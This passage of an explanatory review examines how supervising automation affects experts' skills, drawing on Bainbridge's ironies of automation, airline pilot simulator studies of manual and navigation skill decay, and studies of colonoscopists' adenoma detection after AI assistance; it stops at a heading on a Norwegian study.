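# How experts change when they supervise automated systems instead of making decisions

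## What changes when an expert's job becomes supervising a machine?

In many skilled jobs, people who used to decide and act now spend part of their time watching, approving or correcting what a machine does. Airline pilots watch an autopilot fly most of the route. Radiologists read scans on which software has already marked suspicious areas, and some cancer specialists start from a treatment plan that a computer drafted. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a machine carries out the task and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Research on it goes back to the 1960s and at first dealt with spacecraft, power stations, chemical plants and cockpits, then later with hospitals. Most studies have examined how well the person and the machine perform together, and fewer have examined how the role affects the person.

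### The supervisor's tasks

The idea began in space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours to arrive, so nobody on the ground can steer it by hand. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed dividing control between people on the ground and the computer on board, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco recount in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), a US Army report on air defence.

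*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the term "supervisory control" by comparing the person and the computer to a manager and staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager takes part. In the strict sense, the computer reads its own sensors and corrects the process itself, with only general authorisation from the person. In a looser sense, the term also covers computers that only condense data for display or work out the details of a command.

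They describe the supervisor's tasks as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result to plan better. Sheridan, in *Automation*, adds diagnosis as a separate task. On a flight, the pilot chooses a route and altitude, enters them, checks that the aircraft follows them, works out why if it does not, and takes the controls if necessary. The work becomes intermittent rather than continuous, and more mental than manual. The supervisor can also be left with an odd mix of tasks. In a nuclear power plant, Sheridan and Hennessy note, safety equipment reacts automatically to extreme faults, while the operators do the follow-up and manage the less threatening faults entirely.

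The supervisor usually also remains responsible for the result, which neither list includes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define such oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. They add that an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Someone who lacks either is still responsible but has no means to prevent harm. The stakes can be high, as with the Patriot missile system, which crews in both Gulf wars ran in a fully automatic mode that operators only monitored. The system hit incoming ballistic missiles, but it also made what Hawley and colleagues call an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they attribute to misclassified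 radar tracks.

### Assistance, approval and monitoring

Supervision comes in degrees. Sheridan's scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts regardless of the operator. A coarser division into assistance, approval and monitoring is more useful for studying people, because it is based on what the expert still does.

With assistance, a machine advises the expert, who still makes the decision. Computer-aided detection software works this way, marking suspected abnormalities on medical images or live video. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a program highlights suspect regions on a head CT scan and gives a probability of bleeding, and the radiologist interprets the scan and decides what to do.

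Under approval, the machine produces a finished result and the expert accepts, changes or rejects it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) follows such a system through its first year of routine use in a five-site North American hospital group. The software generates an initial plan of radiation doses that must hit a patient's tumour and spare the healthy organs around it, and clinicians review and adjust the plan. "I approve too quickly," one experienced specialist told the researchers after some months.

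In monitoring, the machine acts by itself while the expert watches and intervenes if something goes wrong. The standard example is a pilot watching an autopilot, which keeps flying the aircraft whether or not the pilot looks at the instruments.

Engineers and lawyers often talk instead about a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", and they use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if the process then produces no output, and on the loop if it produces one anyway but the person can stop or redirect it. By this test, assistance and approval usually put the expert in the loop, and monitoring puts the expert on it. The dividing line falls between two neighbouring steps of Sheridan's scale, one where the computer acts once the operator approves and one where it acts unless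 the operator vetoes in time.

The test classifies people by what their actions cause, not by how much they think, so someone whose signature is required counts as in the loop even if signing has become routine. Baum and Laux accept this but add that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgment provides no oversight.

A finding about one way of supervising a machine may not hold for another, mainly because experts keep practising different parts of their old job in each. A radiologist who reads marked-up scans still searches images every day. A clinician who reviews dose plans practises judging them but has fewer chances to build one from scratch, and a pilot gets no practice in flying by hand while the autopilot is on. Evidence that pilots lose flying skills is therefore a reason to test radiologists for a similar loss, but it doesn't show that they have one.

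Early experiments gave conflicting results. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) mentions a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. In another, people did better by hand when they had a single quantity to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Pilots in a further study reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think about the fault. So even a finding about "monitoring" can't be generalized very far without the details of the task.

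### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper is mostly about industrial plants, but its argument applies to any expert who must take over from a machine.

A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection because they depend on what the machine can't do rather than on what people do well. In practice, the operator's job is to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it is not.

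Taking over from a machine requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Knowing how much to do, and when, takes practice to maintain, and automation removes that practice. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner.

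Knowledge fades as well, because people easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

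When an operator has to take over from the machine, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs to take unusual actions. This calls for someone more skilled and less busy than average, but the operator is out of practice. That also makes the operator busier, because clumsy control actions need further actions to correct them.

Monitoring the machine is no easier. People attend poorly to a display on which almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge thinks another problem is worse. The company installed the computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, so the person monitoring it cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should settle which of them to accept. She concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task".

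The first people to supervise an automated plant were its former manual operators, who had learned their skills before automation. Bainbridge records a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not be expected to have them. If that is right, an automated system can look safe for years because its supervisors trained without it, and a finding of no harm among today's experienced supervisors may not hold for their successors. Doctors now voice much the same worry. In interviews about heart traces for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, one clinician said juniors "born into that system" would lack certain skills.

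The last irony concerns cost: the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

In 1983, only part of this rested on data. Studies had shown a difference between experienced and inexperienced operators, but they compared different people, not the same people over time. Bainbridge cites no measurements of the decay of physical skill, and she raises the point about generations as a worry. She offers a mechanism and a prediction that others could test on pilots and doctors.

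### Human variability as an asset

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's method to the field that took up her work. Human factors is concerned with fitting people and equipment together, and in their account it has treated people as a kind of machine part since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed comparing what humans do better with what machines do better. People look variable and unreliable compared with machines, so the field has tried to control that variability through training, procedures, design and automation.

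Hollnagel and Dekker argue that work as designers imagine it never quite matches work as people do it, and that systems function because people vary what they do to fill the gap. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had to go through an elaborate set-up before each procedure so that a new monitoring system would let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that they came to call the result the "normal" screen, even though they had to set it up each time.

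An experiment on supervisors that scores missed alarms and slow takeovers counts the times a human failed the system, but not the times someone quietly kept it going. It may therefore underrate what supervisors contribute and what an organisation would lose along with their skill. However, Hollnagel and Dekker give cases without counts, so they do not establish how often improvisation rescues a system and how often it causes the trouble. They too would keep variability within acceptable limits.

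### Deskilling and never-skilling

Deskilling here means losing a skill through lack of practice. In an older sense, which goes back to Harry Braverman's work of 1974, a job is deskilled when employers break it into standardised tasks that need less expertise. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, give both meanings in consecutive sentences, which is fairly typical. But a job may demand less skill while the person doing it remains as able as ever. Bainbridge is referring to the job when she describes "deskilled" workers who insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justifies.

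Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill because a machine did the work people learn it from. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces the term to Berzin and Topol, who introduced it together with deskilling and "mis-skilling", which is learning a distorted skill from a machine's errors. In *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues describe a similar idea, "upskilling inhibition", in which a system that always supplies the answer deprives trainees of the practice on progressively harder cases that makes them experts.

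Losing a skill and never learning it call for different studies. To detect deskilling, researchers can test the same people before and after a machine arrives. That test would show no decline in a trainee who never learned to read a scan unaided, so researchers would need to compare people who trained with the machine and people who trained without it. The two groups don't divide neatly into senior and junior staff. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may still be close to a novice with one particular kind of case.

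Few studies in medicine have measured whether AI erodes clinicians' skills. Natali and colleagues systematically searched for papers on AI and deskilling in healthcare and ended up with 22. Six reported interviews about attitudes and beliefs, and the other sixteen were reviews, essays or opinion pieces.

### Cognition, affect and motivation

Supervising a machine might change experts' cognition (skill, attention and judgment), their affect (mood and stress), and their motivation, which overlaps with their sense of who they are at work.

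Researchers measure cognition mostly by performance. They test experts without the machine, count how many of its failures people notice, time how long a takeover lasts, or give people wrong advice and see who follows it. In colonoscopy the usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth. A study can compare this rate in examinations without AI before and after a clinic adopts it, but the comparison is hard to interpret because a score can fall without any loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections to one prominent comparison, namely that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection and that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the scope.

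Researchers measure affect mainly with questionnaires, sometimes alongside bodily signs such as heart rate. An early study, summarised by Bainbridge, correlated features of control systems with operators' own reports of their health and sense of achievement. Operators of highly controllable processes reported low stress and good health, whether the control was manual or came from adequate automatic systems. Operators of fast-moving processes reported high stress and poor health. The study was preliminary and correlational, but it suggests that the design of the job may matter more than whether it counts as supervision.

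Research on motivation relies on questionnaires and interviews, and often starts from self-determination theory, which holds that motivation and well-being depend on autonomy, competence and connection to other people. A related model, SMART work design, rates work by stimulation, mastery, autonomy, relations with others and tolerable demands. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) applied both to eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors filled in questionnaires four times and took part in two workshops, and a researcher sat in on their weekly meetings. With only eight participants, the questionnaire scores could only support what the tutors said in their own words. The tutors were also advanced students taking on a new duty, rather than experts who had lost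 an old one.

Results on one kind of measure can't substitute for results on another. In the radiotherapy study by Ehsan and colleagues, planning became 15% faster and clinicians reported more confidence, but after a few months some of them began to say that their intuition was rusting. Like the confidence, this was self-reported, and testing whether they had lost skill would require having them plan a treatment without the software.

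## Which flying skills do pilots lose when automation does the flying?

Airline pilots offer the best test of Bainbridge's argument that monitoring a machine weakens the skills needed to take over from it, because simulators record how far a pilot strays from the intended path and licensing rules limit how far is acceptable. Pilots of automated airliners can generally still steer by hand, though those who seldom do it are less precise. They have more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as knowing where the aircraft is, what comes next and which instrument to trust. But most studies tested each pilot only once, so they are better at showing differences between pilots than at showing whether a pilot's skills have declined.

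### How unused skills decay

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments until they were proficient, then tested them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls had held up surprisingly well. Their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly, such as recalling a procedure, keeping track of the remaining steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising that something was abnormal. US rules reflect this difference. Pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but they may no longer fly on instruments after six months without flying.

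*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) reviews several possible reasons why steering lasts longer. One is overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after first getting it right. Holding a course gives a learner constant practice at correcting small errors, whereas a checklist step comes up once. Overlearned actions also take less concentration. Another possible reason is how the skills are tested, since a skipped step is an obvious error but a slightly wobbly course may not count as one.

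Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 results that compared people's performance right after training with their performance after a period without practice. On average, performance fell by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks. Contrary to the older account, it fell more on continuous tasks (1.04) than on tasks with fixed steps (0.71), probably because the continuous tasks included problem solving. Cognitive tasks accounted for 85 of the 120 results on continuous tasks, but only 24 of the 58 on fixed-step tasks. The review therefore supports the distinction between physical and cognitive skills better than the one between continuous and fixed-step tasks.

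These averages are hard to apply to an experienced captain. Most of the data came from laboratories, and half of the results covered gaps of one to seven days. Only three covered gaps of more than a year, with an average loss of 1.27. The loss was also smaller after gaps of one to three months than after gaps of a few days, presumably because researchers had used different tasks.

A larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of what they had gained in speed after about 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which is limited to research relevant to workplace training, reports an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relation between the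 loss and the time without practice. Skills fade without use, but we can't predict a pilot's rate of loss from a general curve.

### Flying a Boeing 747 by hand

Airline pilots rarely go months without flying, and in principle they get two kinds of practice even in automated aircraft. Many airlines let them occasionally switch the automation off, and standard procedure requires them to monitor it when it is on, for instance by checking its descent calculation against a rough one of their own. Casner and colleagues tested how well pilots retain their skills under these conditions.

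They recruited 16 volunteers, seven captains and nine first officers, who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the past year. Each spent about five hours in a full simulator, flying into an airport that was new to most of them. A copilot working for the researchers did routine tasks on request but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

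The pilots flew with three levels of automation. In the first, the autopilot and automatic throttle flew the route. In the second, the pilots flew by hand but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the third, called flying on raw data, they used the basic instruments without an autopilot or flight director.

The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the needle showing deviation from the course reached the end of its scale. The table gives the share of assignments with an error. A localizer is the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, a glide slope is the beam that marks the descent path, and a missed approach is the climb a pilot makes after abandoning a landing.

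| Assignment | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: localizer | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: glide slope | not flown | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | not flown | 6% | 13% |
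| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0% | 6% |

During the arrival and approach, performance was not significantly associated with the level of automation or with recent practice. In the missed approach, speed control differed significantly between the two kinds of hand flying. (The paper's text and table differ on which was worse; the figures here follow the table.) Casner and colleagues conclude that the skills were mostly intact but a little rusty, although only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off.

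### Navigating without the flight computer

The 747's flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically. In the next test, the pilots had to navigate using radio beacons on the ground, an older method that requires the pilot to notice when the aircraft reaches each point and then set up the equipment for the next one. All 16 had learned this method thoroughly in training, but none still practised it.

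The pilots could still operate the equipment. Only one had trouble tuning a beacon, and only one had trouble flying to it. They made more errors in keeping track of the flight. Four did not begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and four did not set the final course to the runway. Seven (44%) misidentified the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

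The researchers also introduced three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them. In the first, the pilot's own altimeter lagged behind the true altitude. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did check. When the heading indicator failed, 15 pilots noticed and nine worked out the cause.

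The third failure made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the control column shook, a warning that the wings were about to stall (lose lift). Fourteen correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning no more than twice before they resolved the problem, and the rest set it off 4 to 13 times. Pilots who had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

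Casner and colleagues read these findings as a repeat of the 1971 result, but they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. A wrong heading might reflect a lost skill, or it might reflect an unfamiliar airport and a copilot told not to help. The pilots had also practiced the two kinds of skill by different amounts. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none navigated by beacons, so the experiment can't separate skills that last from skills that pilots still use. It does show that these experienced, active pilots often lost track of a flight once the computer stopped tracking it for them.

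### Wandering thoughts

Casner and colleagues suspected that the pilots who kept their cognitive skills were those who followed along while the computer worked. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether their current thought was about the task at hand, the flight more generally (such as thinking ahead) or something unrelated to the flight. Unrelated thoughts took up 20.0% of the time on autopilot, 11.7% when the pilots flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9% on raw data. In the navigation test, the figure was 20% with the flight computer and 5% without it.

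Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and got more stall warnings (0.76). Mind-wandering was not linked to steering performance. This fits the researchers' explanation that pilots who habitually think about other things while the autopilot is flying stop practising navigation in their heads and lose the skill.

The correlation does not show that this happened. The explanation concerns years of habit in real cockpits, but the researchers measured thoughts during one day in a simulator. The pilots whose minds wandered may have been tired or less interested that day, which could have caused both the wandering and the errors without any loss of skill. Or the weaker navigators may have been weaker all along, and their minds may have drifted because they found it harder to follow what the computer was doing. With only 16 pilots, a correlation of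 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A proper test would randomly assign some pilots to follow the automation actively for several months and then compare their navigation with the others'. Casner and colleagues call for further study and doubt whether people can keep up that kind of monitoring.

### Long-haul and short-haul crews

A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), reached a more pessimistic conclusion about steering. It tested 126 Airbus pilots whom a European airline had picked at random. Random selection matters because volunteers for such a test are likely to be the pilots who trust their own flying. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the same flights and describes the four groups.

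| Group | Pilots | Landings flown in past 30 days | Total flight hours | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich on raw data, in gusty wind and under low cloud. Long-haul crews strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul crews, even though the long-haul captains had the most experience. Whether a pilot flew long or short routes predicted precision better than anything else measured. Recent practice mattered more than total flight hours or the time since flight school.

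*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, most of whom probably belong to the same sample. To pass a licence check, a pilot must stay within one dot of the centre on the localizer and glide slope scales. Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) went outside that limit at some point and would have failed a check on that approach.

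The two teams measured different degrees of precision, which is why this result seems to contradict the finding that the 747 pilots' steering was mostly intact. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, which is well beyond one dot. A pilot could therefore fly badly enough to fail a licence check without the team recording an error. Two of their 16 pilots did reach the end of the glide-slope scale on raw data. All the pilots who strayed that far noticed quickly and broke off the approach, which is the safe response. Together, the results suggest that pilots who seldom fly by hand can still control an airliner but hold it less precisely on course.

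*Stirring the Pot* also compares how short-haul and long-haul pilots corrected deviations from the ideal flight path. Pilots can correct every small deviation, which makes the path oscillate around the ideal line, or accept a small constant offset and save effort. On the glide slope, pilots corrected constantly in 78% of short-haul flight segments, against 57% of long-haul segments. Constant correction is not necessarily more accurate, since both styles can produce the same average error, but the difference suggests that crews with less practice also use a different flying style.

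It is less clear whether automation caused the gap. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which weighed more than four times as much in the simulator. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but each group flew only one type, so a statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of short-haul or long-haul flying. More importantly, both groups fly highly automated aircraft. The short-haul crews had kept their precision despite the automation, apparently because they land about five times as often. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of rarely flying an approach than about the effect of supervising an autopilot.

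In 1995 Veillette compared airline pilots used to automated cockpits with pilots used to conventional ones. When flying by hand, those used to automation strayed significantly further from the ideal path, according to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues.

### The effect of recent practice

Another way to avoid the problem of aircraft type is to compare pilots who all fly the same one. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline directly after their regular licence check. They had to fly an approach and a missed approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. In the previous month, they had flown an average of three extended approaches by hand, and individual totals ranged from none to ten.

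Examiners rated the handling of 78% of the pilots as desirable. They rated the other 22% as tolerable but weak, meaning that their handling did not necessarily endanger the aircraft but that other pilots should not copy it. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and almost always agreed. None of the pilots had failed the check just before, so a pilot can evidently hold a valid licence and still fly poorly by hand on a harder task.

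Recent hand flying influenced pilots' performance, but longer-term manual experience did not. The effect showed in how well they held their airspeed, which matters because poor speed control contributes to many accidents. Ebbatson and the Airbus studies both found that recent practice matters, though they used different aircraft and measured practice differently. If they are right, hours flown by hand early in a career do little to preserve a pilot's skill later.

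Pilots largely choose when to fly by hand, and the better ones may choose it more often, so skill may explain some of the difference in practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a training trade press article about an international survey, provides some evidence for this. One respondent wrote that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones. Others said that pilots fear showing up in the airline's flight-data monitoring if they stray from the expected path, which confident pilots have less reason to worry about. The Airbus comparison is less open to this objection, because a pilot's route network largely determines how often the pilot lands.

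Sunjoo Advani, who heads the company that ran the survey, and his colleagues did not measure skill but questioned training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines (the article also gives the number as 22). Of those questioned, 30% admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots fly by hand. Advani also described flight data from one airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots began using a lot of rudder after they disconnected the autopilot on approach. The landings were not necessarily bad, and he gave no earlier figures for comparison. The article documents concern among instructors and a lack of measurement at some airlines, but not the crisis in its headline. Pilots' own impressions can't replace measurement. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% felt that automated aircraft had weakened their handling, yet pilots in Gillen's study, described in *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), rated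 themselves higher than their simulator flying justified.

### Time away from the cockpit

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined only cognitive skills. It tested 24 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 or Boeing 737. Eight were flying regularly, eight had last flown one of those aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. All flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, divided into seven scenarios, with the automation available. The researchers analysed what the pilots said as they worked, along with video and flight data.

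Pilots' knowledge of the automation appeared to fade most. Those who had been away were less sure how the flight management system interacts with the autopilot and automatic throttle, and some had forgotten where to find information on the displays. Knowledge of how a normal flight should unfold held up well, as did local knowledge, such as the terrain around Phoenix. Among the mental skills, collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to fade more easily than predicting, planning and communicating. The pilots who had been away longest did the first three slightly less often.

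Modern pilots need cognitive skills both to operate the automation and to fly without it, and both kinds fade without use. Supervising the automation gives pilots practice in operating it but much less in flying without it. Pilots who return after a year away may therefore struggle with a system their colleagues use every day, while those colleagues may struggle to navigate by radio beacons.

The study is limited as evidence about automation because it compared pilots who had been flying with pilots who had not, rather than pilots who had flown by hand with pilots who had monitored a computer. Each group had only four pilots per aircraft type, and the conclusions rest mainly on qualitative analysis. Absence also did not explain every difficulty. Half of all participants, including some who were flying regularly, had trouble entering and checking a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies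 while it waits for clearance. Eleven of the pilots who had been away returned for a second test after five months. This makes the study one of the few to follow the same pilots over time, but it followed them through an absence rather than a change of role.

### What an accident can prove

In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, the crew stalled the aircraft while flying by hand, and all 228 people on board died. Haslbeck and colleagues cite the French investigators' 2012 report, along with American reports on two other crashes, as evidence that a lack of recent practice and training had weakened pilots' manual skills.

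Investigators can use flight recorders to reconstruct what a crew did and how the aircraft responded. They can establish that the pilots did not control the aircraft well enough and that better handling would have saved it. Such accidents show that poor manual control can be fatal in a modern airliner. But investigators cannot tell whether the pilots had lost a skill without knowing how the same pilots would have handled the same situation years earlier. The pilots may never have learned to handle it, or surprise and contradictory readings may have kept them from using a skill they still had.

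A single crash also doesn't show how common the weakness is, since other crews may meet the same fault and fly on safely. The 747 simulator experiment with false airspeed readings is more informative. It suggests that even experienced pilots normally have trouble with the first warning, and that they vary widely in how fast they recover. But those pilots knew they were in a simulator, and they flew with a researcher's silent copilot instead of a colleague.

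Ebbatson describes a much less serious accident that raises the same difficulty. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport chose to fly the approach by hand in good weather. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. When they noticed that they were too high, they switched off the flight director and continued on raw instrument data. The aircraft swung above and below the glide slope, lost too much speed and struck its tail on the runway. British investigators judged that the pilot's inadequate manual skill was a significant contributory factor. They could assess how well the pilot flew that day, but they would have needed earlier tests of the same pilot to tell whether the skill had declined. Airlines check their pilots in simulators every year, so they may already hold such records.

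## Do doctors perform worse without AI after working with it?

Colonoscopy, the examination of the large intestine with a camera, offers better data on lost skill than most simulator tests of pilots. Clinics often record what each doctor finds, so researchers can compare the same doctors before and after AI arrives. In a Polish study, experienced doctors found less without AI after they began using it for some of their patients. A Norwegian study and a Japanese study found no decline. These results conflict less than they seem to, and the decline in the Polish study may have more to do with how thoroughly doctors searched than with what they could still recognise.

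### How AI assists a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inserts a flexible tube about as thick as a finger into the patient's large intestine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, an ethnographic study of the procedure, describes the tube's separate channels for light, for air to smooth out the intestine's lining, for water to rinse it and for instruments. The doctor mainly searches for polyps, which are growths on the lining, while slowly withdrawing the tube and watching a screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless the doctor removes them.

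A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the bowel lining. The rate therefore measures diligence as well as skill.

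Computer-aided detection software draws a box around anything in the live colonoscopy video that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one, so using this software is a mild form of the change from deciding to supervising. The software helps only with spotting polyps on the screen. The doctor still steers the tube, rinses the lining and looks behind its folds, and the software cannot mark a polyp that the doctor never brings into view.

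AI usually helps doctors while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Clinics don't always see that gain in routine use. Zhou's own hospital tried a system for three months, found no significant difference in detection (40.1% with AI and 41.8% without) and stopped using it.

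### A lower detection rate in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, reported the decline. Four Polish centres introduced computer-aided detection in late 2021 as part of a trial, which then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI according to their date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

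The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of finding none) were 31% lower than before, an odds ratio of 0.69. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 0.53 to 0.89.

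Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. But these growths were so rare that the figures are also compatible with a drop of nearly half in the detection rate.

Zhou's main concern is that the patients in the two periods may have differed. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, but doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.73, and adjusting for the differences the researchers measured moved it slightly further from 1, so those differences do not explain the fall. Unmeasured differences still could, especially as Zhou could not tell whether every patient in the later group was there by random assignment. If staff had steered patients with more worrying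 signs towards the days with AI, fewer adenomas would have been left to find on the other days.

Sánchez adds two possible causes, the season and longer-running trends. The first period fell mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. All four centres introduced AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed in Polish clinics that winter would look like an effect of AI. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics that had not adopted AI, which would have shown whether AI was the cause.

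Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Workload is another possible cause. In the second period, the doctors did 648 examinations without AI and others with it. If chance split the examinations about evenly between the two, they did around 1,300 in those three months, compared with 795 in the three months before. A busier doctor may withdraw the tube faster, and a faster withdrawal finds fewer adenomas. The article gives no withdrawal times, so readers can't check whether this happened.

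Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which makes a purely local cause, such as a change of staff at one clinic, less likely. But each doctor contributed an average of only about 42 examinations before and 34 after. With so few, chance can easily move one doctor's rate by ten percentage points, and Zhou notes that the numbers were too small to analyse doctors individually. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", which can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it. That seems right, because the fall is too large to dismiss as chance, but a comparison over six months at four centres can't show that AI caused it.

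### No lasting change in Norway

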